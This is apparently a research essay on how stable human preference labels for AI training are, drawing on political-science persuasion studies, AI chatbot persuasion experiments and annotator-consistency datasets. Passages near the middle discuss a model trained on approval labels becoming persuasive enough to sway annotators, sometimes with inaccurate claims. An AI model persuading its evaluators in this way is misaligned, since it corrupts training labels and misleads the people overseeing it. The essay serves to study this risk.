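Published accounts differ on whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) describes them as aware of this, but according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, and then rated it again. The proposal was a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs.

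| Experiment | People compared | Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | Chatbots for Trump and for Harris | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | Chatbots for Poilievre and for Carney | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | 523 | Chatbots for Nawrocki and for Trzaskowski | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics, moderate views | 193 | Chatbots for "yes" and for "no" | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
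| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot for "yes" and a control chatbot | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot for "no" and a control chatbot | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

In the first four rows, the chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so each caused only about half of the difference. The average shift was therefore about 1.5 points for the American candidates, 5 for the Canadian and Polish ones, and 11 for people with moderate views on psychedelics. Strong opponents of legalisation moved about 15 points and strong supporters about 6. The order roughly fits the idea that people resist persuasion more when they know more, but the experiments differ in several other ways.

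The Massachusetts groups were small, which makes their estimates imprecise, but the whole interval for people with moderate views lies above the intervals for all three elections. Selection is a bigger problem than sample size. The row for people with moderate views leaves out everyone who began below 20 or above 80, while the election rows include people at the ends of the scale. A referee in the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out that moving from 100 to 98 may mean very little. However, intended votes show a similar gap between countries. Compared with the opposing chatbot, the chatbot for Harris raised the share intending to vote for her by 3.1 points, while the one for Carney raised his share by 8.4 points.

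Half of the Americans also discussed a personal quality such as integrity instead of a policy, whereas the Canadians and Poles discussed policy. The coefficients in Lin and colleagues' paper imply an American difference of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality. Policy conversations were therefore more persuasive, but this explains only a small part of the gap between the United States and the other two countries.

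Comparing a candidate with a proposal is harder, because a conversation about a ballot measure can cover the whole question, while one about a single policy covers only part of what a voter thinks of a candidate. If someone's view of a candidate's health policy improves by 20 points, and health policy makes up a fifth of their overall judgement, the candidate gains only 4 points. Participants also discussed the issue that mattered most to them, and the same referee noted that they may already have had strong opinions on it. The ballot measure also had no party label, so the experiments can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of having no party to follow.

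One detail in the supplement does link weaker views with larger effects. In the American experiment, people's first ratings and which chatbot they used accounted for 94% of the variation in their final ratings, compared with about 79% in both Canada and Poland. An average shift of 5 points is too small to explain that difference, so individual Canadians' and Poles' ratings must have changed more during a conversation of about eight minutes. Some of this change was probably uneven persuasion, and some was the ordinary instability that panel studies find.

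The experiments also give randomised evidence that information mattered. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the difference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This fits the knowledge account, although chatbots that avoided facts may also have seemed evasive or less competent.

### Did the changes last?

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the initial change remained. They based this estimate on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up.

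With this method, random variation in answers can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose someone who would usually give a rating of 55 happens to answer 50 before the chat, then 55 after it and 55 a month later. The chatbot had no effect, but the data show a five-point change that lasted. Lin and colleagues controlled for the first rating, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their simulations of the method assumed no random error in the first two ratings.

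Comparing the two groups directly after a month avoids this difficulty. The remaining effect was estimated at 26% of the original, or less than one point, and was not statistically significant. For intended votes, a later analysis found a lasting effect on support for Harris but none on support for Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, take the one-third estimate as evidence that the initial shifts were not volatile. That seems too confident, although a small lasting effect is quite possible. The Canadian, Polish and Massachusetts experiments had no follow-up, so whether their larger changes lasted longer is unknown.

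### People on both sides move

People with settled views can also be persuaded. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has found that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to the same information by moving in the same direction, by similar small amounts. He calls this persuasion in parallel. If support for a policy is 30% in one party and 70% in the other, a good argument might raise it to 33% and 73%. The parties still disagree as much as before, so an observer could easily miss that both had moved.

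Parallel persuasion is hard to reconcile with Zaller's resistance axiom, which implies that well-informed opponents of a message should reject it. Lin and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between Harris and Trump supporters in how far the chatbots changed their intended votes. Vargiu and Nai describe a larger project by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. Hackenburg's team estimated that the most persuasive chatbot setup would shift opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Opponents have more room to move toward the chatbot's position, so the larger figure doesn't mean that they were more open-minded, but the chatbots could clearly persuade them.

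Zaller thought people needed cues to resist persuasive messages. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), by Ben Tappin and colleagues, tested this more directly by giving people such cues. It used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Learning that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position did not make partisans less receptive to the messages.

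That result also complicates Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns fail. If a party cue doesn't weaken an argument about policy, it is less obvious why it should weaken an argument about a candidate. Voters may learn most of what they want to know about a candidate from a party label, but much less about whether a policy would work from a leader's opinion. The label would then affect voters by giving them information, as in the Bayesian example, rather than by signaling them to stop listening.

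Loyalty still matters, though. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports a study that stirred up partisan feeling in some participants before showing them civil or uncivil messages. Evidence was less persuasive in the hostile conditions. Real campaigns are often hostile, whereas Lin and colleagues' chatbots were polite, which may be another reason the chatbots did better than canvassers near an election.

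Party identity is very hard to shift. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) confirmed in survey and field experiments that ordinary campaign messages don't change it. They then asked partisans to imagine extraordinary events, such as their own party causing an economic collapse. Of these people, 12% said they would switch parties, compared with 5% of those who imagined things staying as they were. People may predict their own reactions badly, but the result suggests that strong enough evidence might change even a very settled view.

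In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), conversations with an AI chatbot on 60 policy issues shifted people's attitudes by about 13 points. Telling people they were talking to an AI made almost no difference, but telling them it intended to persuade them reduced the shift to 6.3 points. People who had initially supported the chatbot's position less felt more anger and silently argued back more, but the effect of the warning about intent did not vary significantly with prior support.

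Prior support differs from prior knowledge or certainty, so this leaves the main question open. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues found that trust in AI was the most important predictor of how far Canadians moved. In Poland, the most important predictor was age, and older people moved less. Those analyses included political interest but not knowledge of the candidates. A better test would be to teach a random half of the participants about an unfamiliar issue, wait a week, and then have a chatbot argue with everyone. If knowledge makes people harder to persuade, those who had the lesson should move less, even on issues with no connection to a party.

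### Judging something new

Campaigning has little effect by November because voters have already spent months hearing about the candidates from both sides. An annotator reading a new output is more like a voter who encounters an unknown candidate in August, or who first hears of a ballot measure from a canvasser. In those situations, field experiments find effects of around 2 to 5 points, and conversations with chatbots can produce considerably larger ones.

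Survey experiments may be a better guide to annotators than field experiments. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that studies which isolate one part of a campaign from the noise of real politics probably overstate its effect, and that voters' partisan identities may not be fully active in such studies. Annotators work in those conditions. They read an output without interruption from a rival campaign and record a judgement straight away. An effect that wears off by the following week still matters to the developer, because the label is already in the training data.

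Annotators already have standards of accuracy and good writing, just as people in Massachusetts presumably had views about drugs before anyone asked them about the ballot measure. In the Bayesian example, such standards would reduce s, the annotator's initial uncertainty, much as a party label does, but only where the annotator can tell how the standards apply.

An average shift of 11 points also wouldn't reverse every judgement. Someone who moved from 45 to 56 would change a yes-or-no answer, but someone who moved from 20 to 31 would not. Persuasion should therefore reverse labels mostly on pairs that the annotator already finds close, since even a large shift may not be enough when one output is plainly worse.

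The knowledge account is somewhat reassuring, because people who respond to information can learn from a good argument. But a Bayesian reader's accuracy depends on the information they receive and how well they judge its reliability. An annotator who believes an invented statistic will update in the wrong direction, even if their rule for updating is reasonable. According to Vargiu and Nai, the settings that made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate, and the models that gave the most information were both the most convincing and the most prone to error.

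Averages from past campaigns may also understate how persuasive a system trained to win approval could become. Kalla told Grossmann that early experiments on letters encouraging people to vote found essentially no effect, but that letters using social pressure later proved very effective. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues examined 617 adverts that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences in persuasiveness. A campaign can pick the best of a few dozen adverts, while training on preference labels makes a similar selection among far more outputs and repeats it as the model changes.

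Comparing two outputs partly protects annotators from being misled, because one output may expose a mistake in the other, much as hearing both sides limits the effect of a campaign message. This doesn't help when both outputs contain the same mistake, which seems likely enough when the same model wrote them. Annotators usually know that an AI wrote what they are reading, but in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, that knowledge alone did not reduce persuasion. A warning that the model has been trained to win their approval might help, and developers could test this.

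## Observed labels: do annotators agree with themselves and follow their own politics?

Researchers can apply both of Converse's tests, stability and constraint, to annotators. But testing stability requires the same person to judge the same output twice, which developers seldom arrange. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks for machine-written text have no data on whether human raters agree with themselves.

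Ghafouri and colleagues worked around this by searching two published datasets for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same item more than once. They conclude that annotation responses often don't reflect genuine preferences. Both datasets contain scores out of 100, not choices between two outputs. Someone could score a reply 70 one day and 90 the next and still prefer it to the alternative both times, so unstable scores don't necessarily mean unstable preference labels.

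### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes come from annotators who have no preference and answer because the task requires it. Developers should discard them or give them less weight.
- Constructed preferences come from whichever features are salient at that moment. They carry some information, but developers should read them cautiously and improve the question.
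- Measurement artifacts come from a misread reply or a misunderstood scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- Genuine preferences reflect the annotator's values or tastes, even if the annotator hasn't fully worked them out. These are suitable for training.

Converse identified non-attitudes from the pattern of people's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the matter. They accept that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look identical in the data. They also point out that tests of this kind miss some problems. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else.

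### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

The first dataset, PRISM, contains scores that about 1,400 people gave to chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts where the same person had scored both replies, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But the replies differed in 71 of those 136 pairs, so the annotator may have liked one better.

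The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. A robustness check gives a similar overall rate, 55%, but finds 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold that elsewhere yields 683, and these totals are hard to reconcile. If pairs were matched on prompts alone, as the method section describes, the larger set probably contains many different replies to the same question. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves.

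A stricter search, limited to cases with the same prompt, reply and model, left 44 cases with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into their categories.

| Category | Cases | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
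| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among the 44 cases in the table, which were included because their scores differed, not among all annotations. The 25 non-attitudes would be 25% of the total if annotators had scored 100 identical replies twice, but 2.5% if they had scored 1,000 twice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show how common non-attitudes are.

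The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' own judgment, because part of the coding was to decide whether people could plausibly hold a stable preference about a given kind of content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries went into the non-attitude category, as did seven of the eight factual questions. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or writing tasks did. This pattern largely follows from how the cases were coded, though Ghafouri and colleagues take it as evidence that their categories capture something real.

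The greeting is still a good example of a score that doesn't reflect the annotator's values, but the annotator may have had a view of the reply. They may have thought it was perfectly fine each time without knowing what score to give it, and they might always choose it over a rude one.

### One request in two wordings

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was clearly worse.

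| Request, in two wordings | Average scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

In the most extreme case, an annotator gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to surface wording, since both prompts ask for dangerous instructions.

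The average score for the security prompts barely moved, although more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, so some people must have raised their scores while others lowered them. This looks like the random instability that Converse found. The average for the reactor prompts, however, fell by 15 points when the request mentioned maximising power output, which sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal. A person who knows little about reactors might reasonably think this request was milder. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would help.

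They also give an overall inconsistency rate of 36% for this dataset, because scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons. That count includes the four pairs in which one prompt was worse, and an attentive annotator should score those prompts differently. In 106 of the 240 comparisons, annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, and the later analysis treats those judgments as consistent. For the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. These are better estimates of inconsistency, though three pairs can't represent harm judgments in general.

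### How many harm verdicts change?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the majority verdict on a prompt. They grouped the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the annotator's scores. Most annotators averaged below 1. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments rather than being neutral noise. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by over 13 points and changes the majority verdict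 on 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt, in which a prompt counted as harmful if most of its scores were above 50. Filtering out the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%, and filtering out the more consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to add these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

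Even the 11% figure needs to be compared with the result of dropping half the annotators at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a small change in the average can flip the verdict.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of instability, because it compares scores for different prompts. It is closer to a measure of constraint than of stability. An annotator who rates every prompt about child harm at 90 gets a low ratio, while one who separates mild prompts from severe ones within the theme gets a higher ratio, even if the second annotator would give the same scores next week.

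The scale's upper limit may explain some of the link between severity and consistency. Suppose five prompts in a theme deserve scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A lenient annotator who subtracts 20 from each gives scores from 30 to 70, with a variance of 200. A strict annotator who adds 30 gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, because the scale stops at 100, and the variance is 64. The strict annotator looks more consistent, although both apply a fixed standard. Comparing annotators with their own random sets of scores won't fully correct this, because the strict annotator's scores can still vary widely on milder themes.

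The effect reverses at the bottom of the scale, because a lenient annotator would give many prompts 0. The ceiling can therefore produce the observed link only if most themes are fairly severe, which seems likely because 9 of the 14 prompts in the wording comparison had average scores above 50. How much of the 13-point gap the ceiling explains is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

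### Could it be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that annotators were bored or careless. They say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency depends on the content and wording of what they judge.

The second part of this reply is weak, because careless people also respond to content. The theory of satisficing predicts that people put less effort into dull or difficult items, and a reply to "Hello" is very dull. Passing an attention check is better evidence, but someone can pass one and still skim the next reply. The annotator who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the prompt had probably not read the reply.

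The results for individual pairs provide stronger support. The same people who often disagreed with themselves about reactors and app security were consistent about Goldman Sachs, so they can't all have been clicking at random. In a statistical model of the inconsistency ratios, themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variation and annotators for about a tenth. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. Removing a few careless people would therefore leave most of the inconsistency in place, though a person can still be attentive on one theme and careless on another.

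### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a true retest of preference labels. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. They could rate either reply "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same". Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

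They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The table shows what this rate implies under Converse's black-and-white model, in which people either have a fixed view or answer at random.

| First label | Same side three days later | 95% interval | Implied share of fixed views, if chance agreement is 50% | Implied share, if chance agreement is 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 48% | 56% |
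| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 17% | 30% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 36% | 46% |

The last column allows for ties. None of the 75 first labels was a tie, but participants could choose "about the same" on the repeat, which counted as not preferring the same reply. Someone answering at random would therefore pick the original side less than half the time. If random answers on the repeat included ties at the main study's rate of 18%, the chance of picking the original side would be (1 − 0.18)/2, or 41%. With agreement a and chance agreement c, the share with a fixed view is (a − c)/(1 − c). Haldar and Hockenmaier similarly note that chance produces 50% agreement with two equally common labels but only 33% with three.

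These estimates are very uncertain. Even assuming chance agreement is 50%, the interval for the overall share of fixed views is 14% to 55%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people, and those who returned may have been unusually conscientious. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. If it is real, developers who reduce both answers to "chosen" and "rejected" lose useful information about which labels annotators would repeat.

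The black-and-white model is also only one way to explain the result. Leaving ties aside, agreement would be 68% if everyone had a real leaning and chose their preferred reply 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In that case, the labels would be noisy but informative, and collecting more of them would help.

The distinction affects the highest accuracy any model could reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a reward model that predicts "much better" labels with 72.8% accuracy, and compares this with the 73.9% retest agreement as if that were close to the limit. Retest agreement is the limit if some people have fixed views and the rest choose at random. If everyone has a leaning of equal strength, 73.9% self-agreement means that people choose their preferred side about 85% of the time, and a perfect predictor could reach that accuracy.

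The study's design should have favoured stable preferences, because participants judged answers to their own questions and the experimenters selected pairs of replies that differed greatly. Even so, participants switched sides or moved to a tie about a third of the time. Jenke and King found that 23% of survey respondents changed their answer within minutes, and about 35% of Converse's respondents changed sides over two years. The rate for preference labels falls between these two, but the tasks differ too much for the exact order to mean anything.

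### Steadier answers to a different question

Annotators were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where they judged how similar two replies were. Eight annotators rated overall similarity on a five-point scale, and a day later rated similarity of meaning and of form. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs twice, with the replies in reverse order the second time.

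| Similarity of | Identical score on the repeat | Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| The replies overall | 16 of 24 | 0.37 |
| Their form | 18 of 24 | 0.61 |
| Their meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.33 |

No repeated score differed from the original by more than one point. Annotators are also less likely to repeat a score on a five-point scale by chance than to choose the same side of a pair twice. But the repeats came in the same session, sometimes only 12 items later, so annotators may have remembered some of their answers. A three-day gap gives them more time to forget and for other considerations to come to mind.

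The similarity question may also be easier to answer consistently. An annotator judging similarity compares features on the screen, while one choosing the better reply must also decide how much each feature matters. That decision can depend on what comes to mind, so the same annotator might favor brevity on Monday and detail on Thursday. Nobody has asked the same annotators both kinds of question after the same delay, which would show how much of the difference in consistency comes from the question.

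### Disagreement between people is a different quantity

In the similarity study, annotators repeated their own scores more often for meaning than for form, but agreed with each other less about meaning. The difference in self-agreement was small and, with only 24 repeats, could be chance, but annotators were still consistent with themselves where agreement between them was low.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Like most agreement statistics in this field, it usually compares different people. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer reply A and 40 firmly prefer reply B. Two annotators picked at random will agree about 52% of the time, but each will always agree with themselves. Now suppose everyone chooses A 60% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two annotators still agree 52% of the time,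 so the usual statistic is the same, but each annotator also agrees with themselves only 52% of the time.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two older preference datasets, each with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read a sample of these pairs from each dataset to find out why. Length was the most common reason, appearing in 38% of the first sample and 44% of the second. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common, and 24% of the second sample involved errors in the replies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than simple noise.

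That conclusion goes further than their method allows. If one annotator chooses the long reply and another the short one, length plausibly explains the disagreement, but the first annotator may generally like long replies or may just have been impressed by the detail that day. To show a settled taste, researchers would need to find the same annotator preferring longer replies across many pairs, or choosing the same reply again later. The evidence does show that people respond to real features of the replies, which is compatible with either settled tastes or constructed answers.

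More recent work sometimes infers stability from agreement between people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses an average correlation of 0.97 among nine annotators' scores to establish the "stability" of its human ratings. Agreement between annotators doesn't directly show whether any one of them would repeat a score, but the inference is fairly reasonable here because the scores could not correlate so strongly if they were full of independent random error. Low agreement wouldn't show that ratings are unstable, since the annotators could be guessing or could have firm but conflicting views.

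Agreement can also depend on procedure. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe a dataset of news summaries in which agreement between experts rose from 0.41 in the first round of ratings to 0.71 in the second. The summaries were the same in both rounds, so they alone did not determine how much the experts agreed.

### Do labels follow identity and politics?

If labels express settled views, annotators' politics or background should help to predict them, at least where those things are relevant.

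The older evidence comes mostly from ratings of toxic comments. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters found comments more toxic than a control group did. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that such differences seem largest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, such as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. This resembles Converse's issue publics, in which people have real opinions on the controversies that matter to them. A gay annotator may have dealt with a particular insult for years, and so doesn't need to construct a view of it on the spot.

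Effects are much smaller across a broad mix of content. In the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores. Allowing traits to interact, so that the effect of politics could depend on a person's experience of online abuse, raised that share to 6.9%. Prompt features explained 27%. Liberal, male and more educated annotators gave somewhat lower harm scores, while people who had experienced online toxicity gave higher ones.

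Li and colleagues point out that their design limits how much traits can explain, because the prompts range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Nearly everyone will rate a question about the weather below a request for help with child trafficking, whatever their politics. If such differences between prompts accounted for half of all the variation, traits and their interactions would explain about 14% of the remainder, a noticeable but modest share. Political affiliation did change how much weight people gave to child harm, but the effect was tiny, as were those of race and sexual orientation.

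Politically contested content is a harder test. On the social network X's Community Notes, users rate whether short notes that add context to posts are helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares AI-written and human-written notes and estimates each rater's political leaning. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes higher average ratings. Among centrists, 78.5% of ratings for human notes were "helpful", and the share for AI notes was about 10 percentage points higher.

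This suggests that people can judge some qualities of politically relevant text without splitting along party lines. Their politics may still have made a difference, since left and right could disagree about particular notes while both preferring the AI notes on average. The study also didn't test how annotators would respond to two answers that lean towards different parties. Zaller's model predicts a clear split in that case, because annotators would recognise which party each answer favoured.

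### Past labels predict better than demographics

Labels can be only weakly related to demographics without being random. Annotators may have personal tastes that show in their other labels even if their age, race and party predict little about their labels, like the survey respondents whose stable personal views didn't follow ideology.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared these two kinds of information in six datasets. They trained a language model to predict each person's answers to new items from the person's demographics, from examples of their earlier answers, or with no information about the person. They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions. The four large datasets covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments.

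Earlier answers improved the predictions in all four datasets. Demographics were available for three of them and gave a clear improvement only for political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative. For that dataset, demographics were more useful than a written summary of the person's values, which the researchers had generated from some of that person's earlier answers. For hate speech and toxicity, the summary was more useful. So annotators follow their politics mainly when the question is openly political.

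Similar findings come from other tasks. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), five of a Reddit user's comments on similar situations predicted their verdict on a new situation better than demographics or anything else they revealed about themselves. Using many or all of their posts worked less well. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which even a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts produced much better predictions than a model of annotators in general.

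The annotators' earlier answers could not have predicted their later ones if everyone had answered at random, so at least some were applying a standard that carried over from one item to the next. Answers about similar comments were good predictors, which also suggests that many of these standards are fairly specific. Someone's opinion of one family quarrel may help predict their opinion of another but be a poor guide to how they would judge a dispute at work.

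Annotators may not have thought through the standard they apply. Someone who gives everything a high toxicity score, for example, is easy to predict. In the toxicity data, Sorensen and colleagues found that sorting raters into two groups preserved 60% of the useful information about them. Those groups could reflect two sets of values, or one could be strict raters and the other lenient ones. As with the survey answers about invented laws, constraint shows that annotators bring something stable to the task, but it doesn't show that they already had a view of the particular item.

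The evidence is thinnest for ordinary preference labels. Sorensen and colleagues included choices between chatbot replies, but had only about 8,000 labels from 1,400 people, or roughly six each. A person's earlier labels seemed to help predict these choices too, though the estimates were noisy. This evidence doesn't establish that a person's taste in chatbot replies is as predictable as their politics or their view of hate speech.

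### Where labels look most settled

Openly political opinions are the most likely to be settled, because a person's party and past answers both predict them. Opinions about abuse aimed at an annotator's own group probably come next. Judgments of very obvious harm are also likely to be settled, because nearly everyone already holds a strong standard that applies to them. Annotators may never have thought about a specific request for help with trafficking children, for example, but they already have a standard for judging it.

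Judgments of requests in the middle of the harm scale look less settled. Li and colleagues found more disagreement between people at intermediate and fairly high levels of harm, and the wording comparison showed many large within-person changes on the security and reactor prompts, which are both technical. An annotator may firmly oppose helping criminals and still be unable to tell whether a particular question about software would help them. A specialist's labels for such content might be stable where a novice's were not, but neither dataset tests this.

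Ordinary comparisons of quality probably vary too much to have a single place in this order. Annotators who notice an obvious mistake in one reply should label the pair consistently. When both replies are competent and differ mainly in length or tone, the retest suggests that many labels would change within days, especially those marked "slightly better".

Developers could collect better evidence cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate that person's consistency. Even 20 repeats are too few to judge individuals. If an annotator gives the same label on 14 of 20 repeated items, the 95% interval for their consistency is 48 to 85%, which includes both random guessing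 and fairly reliable judgment. But 500 repeats pooled across annotators would be enough to compare broad kinds of content, such as code, medical advice and poems.

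## Annotation experiments: changing the question, the format and the context

Researchers can run split-sample experiments on annotators as well as on survey respondents. They keep the outputs the same and change one feature of the task, such as the wording of the question, the format of the answer or what annotators have just been thinking about.

### Changing only the question

The cleanest test of wording, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a delivery vehicle's routes on a grid instead of text. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught all participants a scoring system in which the vehicle might lose a point for every move, gain one for a coin and gain 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. Because they had all learned the same goals, any effect of the question had to come from how they applied those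 goals.

A route can be good because it scores many points or because it reflects good decisions, and these can conflict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. They asked each of three groups of nine people a different question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in labels towards routes that scored more points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted labels slightly towards better decisions, but this change was not statistically significant.

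A follow-up added random events to the grid and had ten people per group. Neither of its two reworded questions significantly moved labels towards the intended standard, and one moved them significantly towards a different standard. The significant results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the tests compared individual labels, and fifty labels from one person are not independent.

Training worked better than rewording. When the researchers taught people a standard step by step, with practice and feedback, labels moved clearly towards it, whether the standard was points or good decisions. But when people applied their training to a different game, only the points standard carried over, perhaps because the good-decisions standard was tiring to work out.

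Someone with firm views should sometimes answer the two questions differently, because "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" mean different things. These results therefore don't show that people lacked preferences. But a plain "Which do you prefer?" is a problem for developers because it leaves people to pick their own standard, even when they all share the same goals.

There is less evidence about wordings that mean the same thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two requests, each worded in two ways. Scores shifted by an average of 17.7 points out of 100 between wordings. The reported spread implies a shift of more than 25 points for one request and less than 10 for the other. Only one of the shifts was statistically significant. Two requests are too few to show how often rewording changes ratings.

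### Scoring replies and choosing between them

Annotators can choose one reply but give the other a higher score, just as people can choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked how often this happens in 500 pairs of replies from an early open model. Some workers scored single replies from 1 to 7, while others chose the better reply in a pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's answers in each format.

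| Share of pairs | Choice: equal | Choice: reply 1 | Choice: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Reply 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Reply 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs and conflicted on about 59%. Only 14.2% of pairs were reversals, in which one reply scored higher but the other was chosen. In the remaining 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This could happen when both replies are decent, because they can get the same score even if one is slightly better.

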